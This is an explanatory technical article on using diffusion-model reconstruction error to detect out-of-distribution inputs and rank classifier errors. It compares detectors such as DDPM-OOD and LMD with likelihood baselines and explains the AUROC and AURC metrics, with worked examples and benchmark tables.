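# Diffusion-Model Reconstruction Error as an Uncertainty Signal for Classifiers and Out-of-Distribution Detection

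## What reconstruction error is, and the two jobs it is given

A diffusion model is a machine-learning model that generates images, sound or other data by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. It can also reconstruct existing data. For example, a user can add noise to a photograph and run the model to remove it. The reconstruction error is the distance between the result and the original.

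Researchers have proposed using reconstruction error as an uncertainty signal for two jobs. The first is to flag out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, which do not come from the distribution that produced the training data. Inputs that do come from it are in-distribution (ID). The second is to predict when a classifier, a network that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, is wrong. A score can do one job well and the other badly.

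### How a diffusion model learns to remove noise

*Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (Ho, Jain and Abbeel, 2020) describes the version of the diffusion model that later detectors build on. It has two parts, which *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) describes as a fixed encoder and a learnable decoder. The encoder corrupts data and needs no training. The decoder is a neural network, called the denoiser, trained to undo the corruption.

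The corruption takes a single line:

x_t = αx + βε

Here x is the clean input, ε is Gaussian noise drawn independently for each pixel, α is the signal scale and β is the noise scale. The subscript t marks how far the corruption has gone, and the ratio β/α is the noise level. In the 1,000-step schedule that Ho and colleagues used, the noise level rises from 0.01 at the first step, where the noise is barely visible, to roughly 157 at the last, where almost nothing of the image remains. The formula gives the noisy input at any step directly, without computing the earlier steps.

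Training repeats a short loop:

1. Draw an image from the training set, a random step t and a random noise pattern ε.
2. Form the noisy image x_t.
3. Have the denoiser predict ε from x_t and t.
4. Adjust the network to reduce the squared difference between its prediction and the true noise.

The loop needs no class labels. Predicting the noise is equivalent to predicting the clean image, because subtracting β times the estimate of ε from x_t and dividing by α gives an estimate of the clean image.

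No network could recover the exact noise from one noisy image, because many clean images could have produced it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that a network trained on squared error instead learns the best average answer. For the clean image, this is the mean of all images in the training distribution that could have produced x_t, each weighted by its probability given x_t. An ideal denoiser therefore reconstructs even a strange input from the kind of data it was trained on, which makes reconstruction error a candidate for detecting such inputs.

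### From denoising to a score

Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic (2026), in *DUO*, write the reconstruction error as an expected squared distance:

s(x) = E[ ‖D(αx + βε, t) − x‖² ]

D is the denoiser's estimate of the clean input, the squared double bars denote the sum of squared pixel differences, and E is the average over random draws of the noise (and over noise levels, if the user chooses several). In practice, users estimate this average from a small number of draws.

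A toy case shows why one might expect ID inputs to score lower. Suppose the training data are single numbers, half of them −1 and half +1, with a signal scale of 1 and a noise scale of 0.5. The best possible denoiser is then tanh(4y), where y is the noisy number. It returns almost exactly +1 for y above about 0.7 and almost exactly −1 for y below about −0.7. Suppose also that the noise adds 0.3 to each input. The ID input 1 becomes 1.3 and is reconstructed as 1.00, with almost no error. The OOD input 3 becomes 3.3 and is also reconstructed as 1.00, for a squared error of 4. The OOD input 0 becomes 0.3 and is reconstructed as 0.83, for a squared error of about 0.7. Both OOD inputs score higher than the ID input because the denoiser pulls them towards the training data.

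The toy example also hints at a weakness. With very heavy noise, the best denoiser returns a value near 0 for almost any input, so it reconstructs the foreign number 0 more accurately than it does 1, which is a case of reversal. A low reconstruction error shows only that an input is easy to denoise. Concluding that the input belongs to the training distribution takes a further inference, which Javid and colleagues warn can fail.

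### Why likelihood lost favour

Likelihood is an older score that looked more principled than reconstruction error. It is roughly the probability density that many generative models can assign to an input. The proposal to distrust inputs with low density goes back at least to a 1994 paper by Bishop.

In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) tested the rule. They trained Glow, a model that computes exact likelihoods, on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles. They then scored test images from CIFAR-10 and from SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, in bits per dimension, where a lower score means a more likely image. The CIFAR-10 images averaged 3.464 and the SVHN images 2.389. A 32-by-32 colour image has 3,072 dimensions, so Glow gave the SVHN images a higher likelihood by about 3,300 bits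 per image on average, even though it was trained on CIFAR-10.

The whole histogram of SVHN scores was shifted toward higher likelihood, so a few odd images could not explain the result. PixelCNNs and variational autoencoders, two other families of generative model, gave the same ordering. Glow models trained on CelebA, a collection of faces, and on ImageNet also assigned higher likelihood to SVHN than to images from those datasets. However, a Glow model trained on SVHN did not assign the higher likelihood to CIFAR-10.

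*Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021) notes that the problem arises particularly when the out-of-distribution data are in some sense simpler than the training data. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) offers a geometric explanation. In high dimensions, the region where a model's density is highest can contain almost none of its samples. For example, a standard Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions is densest at its centre, but nearly all of its samples lie about 55 units away. An input can therefore have high density without being typical, so the paper proposes testing whether an input's likelihood is close to the usual likelihood of the model's own data.

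Reconstruction avoids using the density. *Denoising diffusion models for out-of-distribution detection* (Graham, Nachev and colleagues, 2022) gives the failures of likelihood as one reason for using reconstruction. Earlier reconstruction-based detectors used autoencoders, networks that compress an input into a narrow internal code and then rebuild the input from it. Their weakness was sensitivity to the width of the code. If the code is too narrow, even ID inputs come back damaged, and if it is too wide, all inputs come back intact, including OOD ones. In a diffusion model, the added noise limits how much information about the input is kept, as the narrow code does in an autoencoder, but a user can change the amount of noise after training. Graham and colleagues' detector, DDPM-OOD, uses this flexibility to reconstruct each input from many noise levels.

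### A street sign and a blurred cat

A street sign is OOD for a diffusion model trained on photographs of faces. If the denoiser restores the sign poorly and the score is high, the detector has worked as intended. This result doesn't depend on any classifier's accuracy, and a classifier that names people from their faces would have no correct answer for a street sign anyway.

The second job is error ranking, also known as misclassification detection, which means giving misclassified inputs higher uncertainty scores than correctly classified ones. For example, a classifier that separates cats from dogs might label a blurred photograph of a cat "dog". If the training set contained many blurred photographs, this one is ID, but it should still score higher than the photographs the classifier labels correctly. It is not at all obvious that reconstruction error can do this. The photograph resembles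 the training data, and blur removes the fine detail that is hardest to restore, so the denoiser may well return a close match.

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, treated the two as separate but related problems. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, complain that later work does not keep them clearly separate. Papers on OOD detection commonly say their purpose is to prevent classifier failures, but then test against a label that records only whether an input is an outlier. That label does not always match whether the classifier is wrong. An ape of a breed absent from the training set may count as an outlier even though the classifier correctly calls it an ape. The blurred cat is an inlier even though the classifier is wrong, so a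 standard OOD test rewards a detector for letting it through.

Another reason to keep the evidence for the two jobs apart is that reconstruction error, as defined above, depends only on the input and the diffusion model. An image therefore gets the same score whichever classifier is used, even though different classifiers may get different images wrong. The score can rank a classifier's errors only if the images that are hard to denoise also tend to be the ones that classifier gets wrong, and this has to be tested on that classifier's mistakes.

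### Measuring a ranking

The baseline for any new score is the maximum softmax probability (MSP), which requires no extra computation. Most classifiers end in a softmax, a function that turns raw outputs into probabilities that sum to 1. MSP is the probability of the top class, and a low value serves as the warning. Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed it as a baseline for both jobs. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) still described it as hard to surpass. Jaeger and colleagues compared it with a range of specialised methods and found none that beat it across a realistic mix of failures, although some OOD methods did better on images from entirely different datasets.

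Such comparisons usually use the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen positive case (an OOD input or a wrong answer, depending on the job) gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen negative case. A value of 1 means a perfect ranking and 0.5 means a random one. The table lists five invented predictions, enough to compute the AUROC by hand, from the lowest reconstruction error to the highest. Its last two columns show what happens if a user accepts the answers one by one in that order.

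| Prediction | Reconstruction error | Classifier's answer | Share accepted | Error rate among accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | right | 1/5 | 0 |
| B | 0.20 | right | 2/5 | 0 |
| C | 0.30 | wrong | 3/5 | 1/3 |
| D | 0.40 | right | 4/5 | 1/4 |
| E | 0.50 | wrong | 5/5 | 2/5 |

Pairing each of the two wrong answers with each of the three right ones gives six pairs. E scores higher than all three right answers, which gives three correctly ordered pairs. C scores higher than A and B but lower than D, which gives two more. The AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

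On real data, Hendrycks and Gimpel found that MSP ranked a CIFAR-10 classifier's errors with an AUROC of 0.93, and a CIFAR-100 classifier's with 0.87. An AUROC far below 0.5 means that the score ranks the cases backwards. Graham and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.061 for the likelihood of a model trained on CIFAR-10 when the OOD images were house numbers. The typicality test raised this to 0.886, but its AUROC was only 0.403 when the OOD images were faces. Reconstruction error can also rank cases backwards, and that of an ordinary autoencoder had an AUROC of 0.032 on the house numbers.

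When AUROC is used to score error ranking, it does not reflect how many mistakes the classifier makes. A method that changes the classifier's training can therefore raise its AUROC by adding easily spotted mistakes, even though the system gets worse. For this reason, Jaeger and colleagues recommend the AURC, the area under the risk-coverage curve. This curve plots the last column of the table against the one before it, and a smaller area is better. Joining the five points with straight lines, and extending the curve flat to zero coverage, gives an AURC of about 0.16. If C and D swapped places, the ranking would be perfect and the AUROC would be 1. The AURC would fall only to 0.09, because two of the five answers would still be wrong.

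### Ranking, calibration and spread

AUROC and AURC depend only on the order of the scores, while calibration depends on their values. A classifier is calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that 80% of the answers given a probability of 0.8 are right. If a classifier gave each of the five answers in the table a probability of 0.6, it would be perfectly calibrated on them, because three of the five are right, but its identical probabilities would be useless for deciding which answers to check.

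Reconstruction error is a squared distance with no upper limit, not a probability. Multiplying every score by a thousand would leave the AUROC and the AURC unchanged, because both depend only on the order of the scores. MSP looks like a probability, but Hendrycks and Gimpel caution against reading it as one. The wrong answers of their CIFAR-10 classifier had an average MSP of 80%, and a classifier of handwritten digits gave random noise an MSP of 91%. For many uses, the order is enough. Jaeger and colleagues point out that a user who wants to reject the most doubtful 20% of cases can find the cut-off on a validation set without calibrating the scores.

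It also matters whether a method measures the error of one reconstruction or the spread of several, each made from the same input with fresh noise. In the toy case with light noise, the foreign number 3 comes back as 1 on practically every attempt, so the error is large but the spread is close to zero. A method that used only the spread would wrongly accept 3. The foreign number 0 comes back sometimes near +1 and sometimes near −1, so the spread is wide even though the average reconstruction equals the input. The expected squared error captures both effects, since it is the squared distance between the input and the average reconstruction plus the variance of the reconstructions around that average.

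## Computing the score

The formula for reconstruction error leaves the user to decide how much noise to add, how to remove it and how to measure the distance. For a single image, the computation runs as follows:

1. Choose one or more noise levels.
2. Add noise to the image at each level.
3. Reconstruct the image from each noisy copy.
4. Measure the distance between each reconstruction and the original.
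5. Repeat with fresh noise if the distances vary too much from one draw to the next.
6. Rescale the distances using ID images held out from training, and combine them into one number.

### One denoising step or a full chain

The quickest reconstruction takes one function evaluation, a single forward pass of the denoiser. Javid and colleagues compute the reconstruction part of their detector this way, at steps 10, 25, 50, 100 and 150 of a 1,000-step schedule. On the schedule that Ho and colleagues used, those steps correspond to noise levels from under 0.05 to about 0.5.

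The alternative is a full reverse chain. The model removes a little noise, takes the result as its next input, and repeats until no noise remains. Each step requires one function evaluation.

A single step returns an average of the possible clean images, which is blurred when the noise is heavy, while a full chain returns one sharp image. In the toy case from the previous section, where the training values are −1 and +1 and the noise scale is 0.5, one step from the noisy number 0.3 gives 0.83. From the same starting point, an ideal random chain ends at +1 about 92% of the time and at −1 otherwise.

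For in-distribution inputs, an ideal random chain produces a sharper image than an ideal single step but has exactly twice the expected squared error. The error doubles because the original and the chain's reconstruction are independent draws from the same set of candidates, so their variances add. A threshold set for one method therefore won't work for the other.

### DDPM-OOD

DDPM-OOD, the detector of Graham and colleagues, runs full chains from 100 different noise levels:

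1. Train a diffusion model with 1,000 noise steps on ID images.
2. Make 100 noisy copies of the test image, at starting levels spaced evenly along the schedule.
3. Run a reverse chain from each copy back to a clean image, moving ten steps at a time.
4. Measure the distance between each reconstruction and the original in two ways. One is the mean squared error (MSE) over pixels. The other is LPIPS, which passes both images through an image classifier and compares the network's internal activations.
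5. Convert each of the 200 distances to a z-score. To do this, subtract the mean distance of ID validation images at the same starting level, and divide by their standard deviation.
6. Average the 200 z-scores.

The third step uses a fast sampler called PLMS, which combines the denoiser's current noise estimate with earlier ones to take larger denoising steps. Reconstruction takes one evaluation of the denoiser from the lowest starting level and 100 from the highest, so the 100 reconstructions take 1 + 2 + … + 100 = 5,050 evaluations in total. Without the larger steps, they would take 50,500.

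A smaller example, with three noise levels and one distance, shows what the z-scores do:

| Noise level | Error of the test image | Mean error of ID images | Standard deviation of ID errors | z-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.010 | 0.008 | 0.001 | 2.0 |
| Medium | 0.040 | 0.035 | 0.005 | 1.0 |
| High | 0.090 | 0.095 | 0.010 | −0.5 |

The average z-score is 0.83. Summing the raw errors instead would barely distinguish this image from an average ID image, with a total of 0.140 against 0.138, because the large errors at the high noise level outweigh the small ones at the low level.

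How far a score of 0.83 lies above the ID average depends on how the three z-scores vary together. If they always rise and fall together, it lies 0.83 standard deviations above. If they are independent, their average varies less, and the same score lies 1.44 standard deviations above. Javid and colleagues deal with this by standardising again after combining the noise levels. They use 500 ID images for calibration.

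Averaging also lets a low error cancel a high one. An image with z-scores of 3 and −3 gets a score of 0, the same as an image whose errors are both average. Graham and colleagues tried a one-class support vector machine and a Gaussian mixture model, which learn the joint pattern of ID errors and could in principle flag the first image. Neither method beat averaging on any of their 15 pairs of datasets. The researchers suspect that both overfitted to noisy measurements.

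### Too little noise and too much

When very little noise is added, the denoiser only has to remove a faint grain, which it can do even for unfamiliar images. Suppose the training data are single numbers drawn from a standard Gaussian, and the signal scale is 1. At a noise level of 0.1, an ideal denoiser has an expected squared error of 0.0099 on the typical input 1 and 0.0107 on the outlying input 3. Random variation between noise draws would hide this 8% difference. At a noise level of 1, the expected errors are 0.5 and 2.5.

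With very heavy noise, a single denoising step returns something close to the average of all the training images, whatever the input. Javid and colleagues prove that, for mixtures of Gaussians, the error becomes the squared distance between the input and this average. A flat, blurry image close to the average could therefore score near zero, as the foreign number 0 does in the toy example. A full denoising chain instead produces practically a new random sample, so its error measures the distance between two unrelated images.

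Graham and colleagues saw the transition in a model trained on house numbers. Reconstructions of house numbers still resembled the originals when the chain started from step 500 or 600 of 1,000. Reconstructions of OOD images began to differ from the originals at a starting step of 100 and had lost almost all resemblance by step 400. From about step 700, the model mostly generated new images.

*Diffusion-based Layer-wise Semantic Reconstruction for Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) gives the clearest measurement of both failures, using a detector that adds noise to an image's features instead of its pixels. Yang, Cheng and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10, varied the starting step on a 100-step schedule, and averaged the AUROC over six OOD datasets. With all three distances they tried, detection was poor at step 1, best between about steps 3 and 10,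 and worse again beyond that. The step numbers do not carry over to other detectors, because step 10 of 100 and step 10 of 1,000 can mean very different amounts of noise.

The best noise level also depends on the OOD images, which the user usually doesn't know in advance. Graham and colleagues tested a detector that used pixel error at a single noise level. Starting reconstruction at step 500 instead of step 250 raised the AUROC from 0.378 to 0.510 for a CIFAR-10 model tested on house numbers. The same change lowered the AUROC from 0.904 to 0.748 for a house-number model tested on CIFAR-10.

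DDPM-OOD treats noise as an adjustable bottleneck and uses 100 noise levels, so nobody has to pick the right one. Including uninformative levels did little harm, since dropping the highest starting levels never improved the average result compared with using the full set.

A user who can run only a few reconstructions should use mostly lower starting levels, but include some higher ones. Keeping only the lowest fifth of the levels reduced the number of function evaluations to 210. For a model trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing, it also reduced the AUROC against handwritten digits from 0.974 to 0.697.

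Image size also matters. Doubling the number of pixels along each side of a picture makes every object cover four times as many pixels. Averaging over them halves the effective noise, so the object stays recognisable at about twice the noise level. Graham and colleagues suggest a related explanation for their strong results on larger medical images, where more of the 100 reconstructions remained informative.

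Adding noise limits the information the model receives about the input only if the model doesn't also get that information another way. Demircan-Tureyen, Lucka and van Leeuwen (2024) ran into this problem in *Exploring Out-of-distribution Detection for Sparse-view Computed Tomography with Diffusion Models*. A CT scanner takes X-ray projections of an object from many directions, and sparse-view CT takes only a few, to reduce the radiation dose. Filtered backprojection, a standard way of turning projections into an image, then produces a degraded image, and there is no clean original to compare a reconstruction with.

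The researchers trained a diffusion model on one handwritten digit and treated the other digits as out-of-distribution (OOD). They added some noise to the degraded image and started the reverse chain from there. Their results suggest that detection can work if the measured projections guide the chain and the error is the difference between those projections and those of the finished reconstruction. However, the guidance sometimes helped the model reconstruct the OOD digits well too. A weighting scheme made the detector more robust when the measurements were highly informative, but worsened detection in some other cases.

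### LMD: hiding part of the image

Noise is not the only way to remove information. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection with Diffusion Inpainting*, hide part of the image and have the diffusion model fill it in, which is called inpainting. A model trained on faces should fill the gaps in a face correctly, but it should put something out of place into a picture of a fire hydrant. Their detector, Lift, Map, Detect (LMD), works as follows:

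1. Divide the image into an 8-by-8 grid and hide every other square, as on a checkerboard.
2. Start a reverse chain from pure noise. After each denoising step, overwrite the visible squares with the original pixels, noised to the current level.
3. When no noise remains, measure the LPIPS distance between the result and the original.
4. Swap the hidden and visible squares and repeat, for ten attempts in total.
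5. Take the median of the ten distances.

Swapping the squares ensures that every part of the image is hidden in half of the attempts. The median limits the influence of an occasional lucky or unlucky reconstruction, and it worked better than the mean in preliminary tests. Detection improved with more attempts, but the gains levelled off around ten.

The mask can fail in the same two ways as noise. If it hides too little, every image comes back almost intact, and if it hides too much, even ID images come back changed. Liu and colleagues varied the mask for a model trained on handwritten digits and tested on Japanese characters. The AUROC was 0.997 with a 16-by-16 checkerboard, 0.984 with the 8-by-8 checkerboard and 0.923 with a 4-by-4 checkerboard. It fell below 0.5 with a single square in the centre, even though that square covered only a quarter of the image and the checkerboards covered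 half. The size of each gap evidently matters more than the total area hidden.

On larger photographs of faces, the bigger gaps worked slightly better. Liu and colleagues suggest that faces are so regular that a model can guess a large missing region.

Replacing the mask with ordinary noise at step 500 of 1,000, while keeping LPIPS and the ten attempts, lowered the AUROC only from 0.992 to 0.976 for a CIFAR-10 model tested on house numbers. The choice of distance measure had a far larger effect.

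### Choosing a distance

The table gives the AUROC of both detectors with different distances. CIFAR-100 contains photographs much like those in CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes, and KMNIST contains Japanese characters.

| Detector | ID images | OOD images | MSE | LPIPS | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMD | CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 0.155 | 0.992 | not tested |
| LMD | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.548 | 0.607 | not tested |
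| LMD | KMNIST | Handwritten digits | 0.835 | 0.978 | not tested |
| DDPM-OOD | CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 0.402 | 0.985 | 0.979 |
| DDPM-OOD | CIFAR-10 | Faces | 0.703 | 0.505 | 0.685 |
| DDPM-OOD | House numbers | Faces | 0.997 | 0.875 | 0.996 |

Both columns of the first row use the same diffusion model and reconstructions, so switching from pixel error to LPIPS alone turns a strong reversal into almost perfect detection. Pixel error does better in the last two rows, however. Graham and colleagues combine the two distances because each fails on some pairs of datasets, and the combination is seldom much worse than the better of the two.

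Liu and colleagues also tried SimCLRv2, a network that learns image features without labels, and measured the angle between the original's features and the reconstruction's. This raised the AUROC for CIFAR-100 from 0.607 to 0.713 but did slightly worse than LPIPS on house numbers.

A feature distance relies on knowledge from outside the diffusion model. DDPM-OOD's LPIPS uses AlexNet, a classifier trained on a large collection of photographs, and that training may partly explain why LPIPS works well on photographs. The same features may not help with radar images or sensor readings, so users with such data should compare several distances before relying on one.

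### Reconstructing features instead of pixels

Yang and colleagues do not reconstruct the image. They argue that a pixel model uses capacity on details unrelated to the image's content, and that these details make ID and OOD inputs harder to tell apart.

The method first passes the image through EfficientNet-b4, a network already trained on the ImageNet collection of photographs. It collects the feature maps from five stages of the network, from early stages that respond to simple patterns to later ones that respond to more abstract content. It then averages each map to one number and standardises the numbers within each stage, producing a list of 720 numbers that describes the image.

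A small diffusion model, trained on features from ID images, adds noise to an image's features and then removes it step by step. The main score uses the cosine similarity between the original and reconstructed feature vectors, which depends on their directions but not their magnitudes. The method computes this similarity for each of the five stages, averages the results and reverses the sign, so a higher score means a less familiar image.

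The researchers also tried the mean squared error of the features, and the change in that error between the first and last rounds of training. They tried the second score because they expected training to reduce the error more on ID images than on OOD images. It requires keeping an early copy of the model and ran at about a quarter of the speed of the other two scores.

The method is fast because it works with 720 numbers. It processed about 1,000 images per second, compared with 11 for DDPM-OOD in the same comparison. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the score can only be as good as the features. Averaging each feature map also discards most of the information about where things are in the image, so the method may overlook an unusual arrangement of familiar parts.

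Detection performance depends on the diffusion model as well as the pretrained network. Replacing the diffusion model with an autoencoder on the same features lowered the average AUROC on seven OOD datasets from 0.997 to 0.812.

### What the score costs

Javid and colleagues timed several detectors on one NVIDIA A100 GPU, processing one image at a time. LMD needed 10,000 function evaluations and 190.85 seconds per image, while DDPM-OOD needed 350 evaluations and 3.62 seconds.

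The LMD figure corresponds to ten attempts of 1,000 steps each. The DDPM-OOD figure is close to the 343 evaluations that Graham and colleagues needed when they cut the number of reconstructions from 100 to seven, which lowered their AUROC by 0.03 on average. The original method uses 5,050 evaluations and would take about 52 seconds per image at the same speed per evaluation.

Using 25 reconstructions is a reasonable compromise between the two. DDPM-OOD then needs 1,225 evaluations, or about 13 seconds at that speed, and loses only 0.006 AUROC on average. A score that uses single denoising steps needs only five evaluations, or about 0.05 seconds, with one noise draw at each of five levels.

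Running reconstructions from different starting levels in parallel on extra hardware can shorten the wait, but the steps within each reconstruction must run in order because each needs the previous step's result. Graham and colleagues consider their method suitable for medical imaging, where a warning within minutes may be acceptable, but less suitable for self-driving cars.

### Errors that come from the computation

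The detectors described so far all add random noise. Inversion instead runs a deterministic sampler backwards from the image to a noisy version, then forwards again. DiffPath, one of the detectors Javid and colleagues timed, follows this kind of backward path but scores the path rather than the reconstruction.

Inversion is a poor basis for reconstruction error. A deterministic sampler approximates a smooth path between the image and the noise. If it followed that path exactly in both directions, it would reconstruct every input perfectly, whether or not the input was in-distribution. Any reconstruction error therefore comes from finite step sizes and rounding.

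The toy case with training values −1 and +1 shows how misleading this can be. Suppose the sampler goes from noise level 0.5 to 1 in one large step, then steps back. In each step it keeps the denoiser's estimate of the clean number and rescales the remainder in proportion to the noise level. The OOD input 3 moves to 5 and returns as 3.00. The OOD input 0 stays at 0. The ID input 1 moves to 1.001 and returns as 0.88, so only the ID input has a visible error. This happens because the denoiser's estimate for this input is 1.00 at the lower noise level and 0.76 at the higher one, so the step back doesn't undo the step out.

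Smaller steps reduce this error, but the return path can magnify what remains. Near the midpoint between the two training values, a discrepancy of 0.001 at noise level 1 grows to about 0.18 by noise level 0.25. The same may happen with images that lie between two familiar kinds. A simple check is to double the number of steps and recompute the scores. If the scores fall sharply, the original ones mostly reflected the step size.

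## Testing it on out-of-distribution inputs

Researchers test reconstruction error as an out-of-distribution detector by scoring held-out in-distribution images and images from another source, then computing the AUROC.

### What a sound test needs

The difficulty of the test depends mostly on the OOD images. House numbers look nothing like faces, so telling them apart is weak evidence that the method works. A sound test uses several OOD datasets, ranging from clearly different images to near-OOD images, which resemble the training data. It also swaps the training and OOD datasets in each pair, because a method that detects CIFAR-100 images with a model trained on CIFAR-10 may fail in the other direction.

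Researchers must choose the noise level, the distance measure and every other setting without looking at the OOD test images. In single-noise-level tests by Graham and colleagues, a later starting step improved detection on one pair of datasets and worsened it on another. Someone who picked the better step for each pair after seeing the results would report a combination of results that no single setting achieves.

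The baselines should include methods that need little computation, such as the average brightness of an image or an autoencoder, which needs only one forward pass. If either separates the two sets as well as a diffusion model does, the diffusion model adds computation without improving detection. A user who already has a classifier should also test its maximum softmax probability (MSP).

The number of test images limits how finely a test can distinguish detectors. Javid and colleagues used 500 ID and 500 OOD images per pair. At that sample size, an uninformative score would produce an AUROC between about 0.46 and 0.54 in 19 tests out of 20.

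A rough calculation converts AUROC into the share of OOD images a detector catches. Suppose that ID and OOD scores follow bell curves of the same width, and that the user sets the threshold so that 5% of ID images cause a false alarm. The detector then catches about 95% of OOD images if its AUROC is 0.99, 32% if it is 0.80 and 11% if it is 0.62. At an AUROC of 0.5, it catches 5%, which equals the false-alarm rate.

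### The original results

Graham and colleagues tested DDPM-OOD, their detector that combines reconstructions from 100 noise levels, on 15 pairs of datasets. They trained a separate model on each of Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10, CelebA faces and SVHN house numbers. DDPM-OOD averaged an AUROC of 0.795, compared with 0.718 for the strongest baseline, density-of-states estimation (DoSE), and it beat DoSE on 13 of the pairs. DoSE takes several statistics from a likelihood model and checks whether their combination is unusual.

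Seven pairs each consisted of two different datasets. DDPM-OOD scored between 0.974 and 1.000 on six of them and 0.685 on the seventh, which tested a CIFAR-10 model on faces.

The other eight pairs used flipped copies of the ID images. DDPM-OOD scored 0.933 on upside-down faces but only 0.632 on upside-down CIFAR-10 photographs. It scored about 0.50 on mirror images from both datasets. The test counts mirror images as OOD, but the low score on them is hardly a failure, because a mirrored face photograph is still an ordinary face photograph and a user would have little reason to reject it.

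DDPM-OOD's advantage over simpler baselines in these tests was its consistency. With house numbers as the training set and CIFAR-10 as the OOD set, an autoencoder scored 0.994, and both plain likelihood and DDPM-OOD scored 0.990. With the datasets swapped, both baselines ranked the images in almost the reverse of the correct order, while DDPM-OOD still scored 0.979.

Graham and colleagues also used six kinds of medical image, such as hand X-rays and head CT scans. They trained a model on each kind and treated the other five as OOD, at two image sizes. DDPM-OOD scored at least 0.993 in all 12 tests, and a plain autoencoder scored at least 0.895. However, a hand X-ray and a head CT scan are easy to tell apart. Hospitals may care more about an unusual scan of the expected body part, which these tests did not include.

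The tests also left out the standard near-OOD pair, CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100.

### A later comparison on 12 pairs

Javid and colleagues included that pair when they compared their own detector with a dozen older ones. They used CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, CelebA and SVHN, treating each in turn as in-distribution and the other three as out-of-distribution. For the diffusion-based baselines, they ran the official code where it existed and otherwise followed the published settings.

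The table gives the AUROCs for DDPM-OOD, LMD (which hides parts of an image and has the model fill them in) and the typicality test, the likelihood-based score with the highest average.

| ID images | OOD images | DDPM-OOD | LMD | Typicality test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.922 | 0.886 | 0.676 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-100 | 0.928 | 0.848 | 0.655 |
| CelebA | SVHN | 0.992 | 0.950 | 0.773 |
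| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.618 | 0.601 | 0.558 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.944 | 0.821 | 0.714 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.642 | 0.834 | 0.469 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 0.462 | 0.569 | 0.538 |
| CIFAR-100 | CelebA | 0.496 | 0.595 | 0.464 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 0.870 | 0.748 | 0.648 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.963 | 0.780 | 0.957 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-100 | 0.972 | 0.749 | 0.961 |
| SVHN | CelebA | 0.996 | 0.872 | 0.994 |
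| Average | | 0.817 | 0.771 | 0.701 |

DDPM-OOD averages 0.817, but its scores vary widely. It is reliable when the training data are narrow, averaging 0.947 for the face model and 0.977 for the house-number model. For the CIFAR-100 model, whose training photographs cover 100 classes, it averages 0.61. With this model, it cannot distinguish faces from CIFAR-100 photographs at all, and its score of 0.462 on CIFAR-10 images is at the edge of the range expected from chance.

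Six of the 12 pairs also appear in the original study. DDPM-OOD averaged 0.940 on these six in the original study and 0.910 in the later comparison. The gap may come from the faster settings that Javid and colleagues used, since a similar cut in function evaluations lowered scores by 0.03 on average in the original study. The original results therefore hold up well. DDPM-OOD averaged only 0.724 on the six new pairs, all of which involve CIFAR-100.

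LMD did less well in the rerun. Its developers had reported an AUROC of 0.992 for a CIFAR-10 model tested on house numbers, but the rerun gave 0.821. LMD still beat DDPM-OOD on three pairs, all with CIFAR models, and did so clearly on CIFAR-10 against faces.

The five likelihood-based scores averaged between 0.576 and 0.701, but those figures depend heavily on who ran the baseline. DoSE averaged 0.890 on the six shared pairs in the original study and 0.752 in the later one. WAIC, another baseline, lowers an image's likelihood when several separately trained models disagree on it. With CIFAR-10 as the training data and house numbers as the out-of-distribution images, Graham and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.060 for WAIC, while Javid and colleagues report 0.760. Reconstruction error outperforms likelihood on average in both studies, but the size of its lead is uncertain, since DDPM-OOD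 leads DoSE on the shared pairs by 0.05 in one study and 0.16 in the other.

A reconstruction score that takes much less compute did surprisingly well. Used alone, the single-step pixel error from Javid and colleagues' detector averaged 0.704 over the 12 pairs. On the three pairs that used house numbers as OOD images, it averaged only 0.276, because it usually gave the house numbers lower errors than the in-distribution images. On the other nine pairs it averaged 0.847, against 0.778 for DDPM-OOD. The full chains and the second distance measure are therefore useful mainly for preventing that reversal, and a user whose OOD images would never cause it might do better without them. Newer measurements taken from diffusion models raised the average over all 12 pairs to as much as 0.897.

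### Near-OOD images

Reconstruction error is weak on near-OOD images, the ones a user is most likely to miss by eye. Javid and colleagues added TinyImageNet, another collection of everyday photographs, as an OOD set for both CIFAR models. DDPM-OOD scored 0.570 with the CIFAR-10 model and 0.457 with the CIFAR-100 model. Across the four near-OOD pairs, including the two in which one CIFAR dataset is the OOD set for the other, DDPM-OOD averaged 0.527 and LMD averaged 0.580. DDPM-OOD's best near-OOD result was 0.618. By the rough conversion above, a detector with that score catches about one OOD image in nine at a 5% false-alarm rate.

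High scores on near-OOD pairs also need checking. DiffPath, a detector that scores the path from an image towards noise, reached 0.993 on TinyImageNet with CIFAR-10 as the ID set but only 0.554 on CIFAR-100, although both OOD sets contain everyday photographs. The researchers had to shrink the larger TinyImageNet pictures, and the detector may have responded to traces of the resizing rather than to the content of the photographs. Applying the same resizing and compression to both sets would test this explanation.

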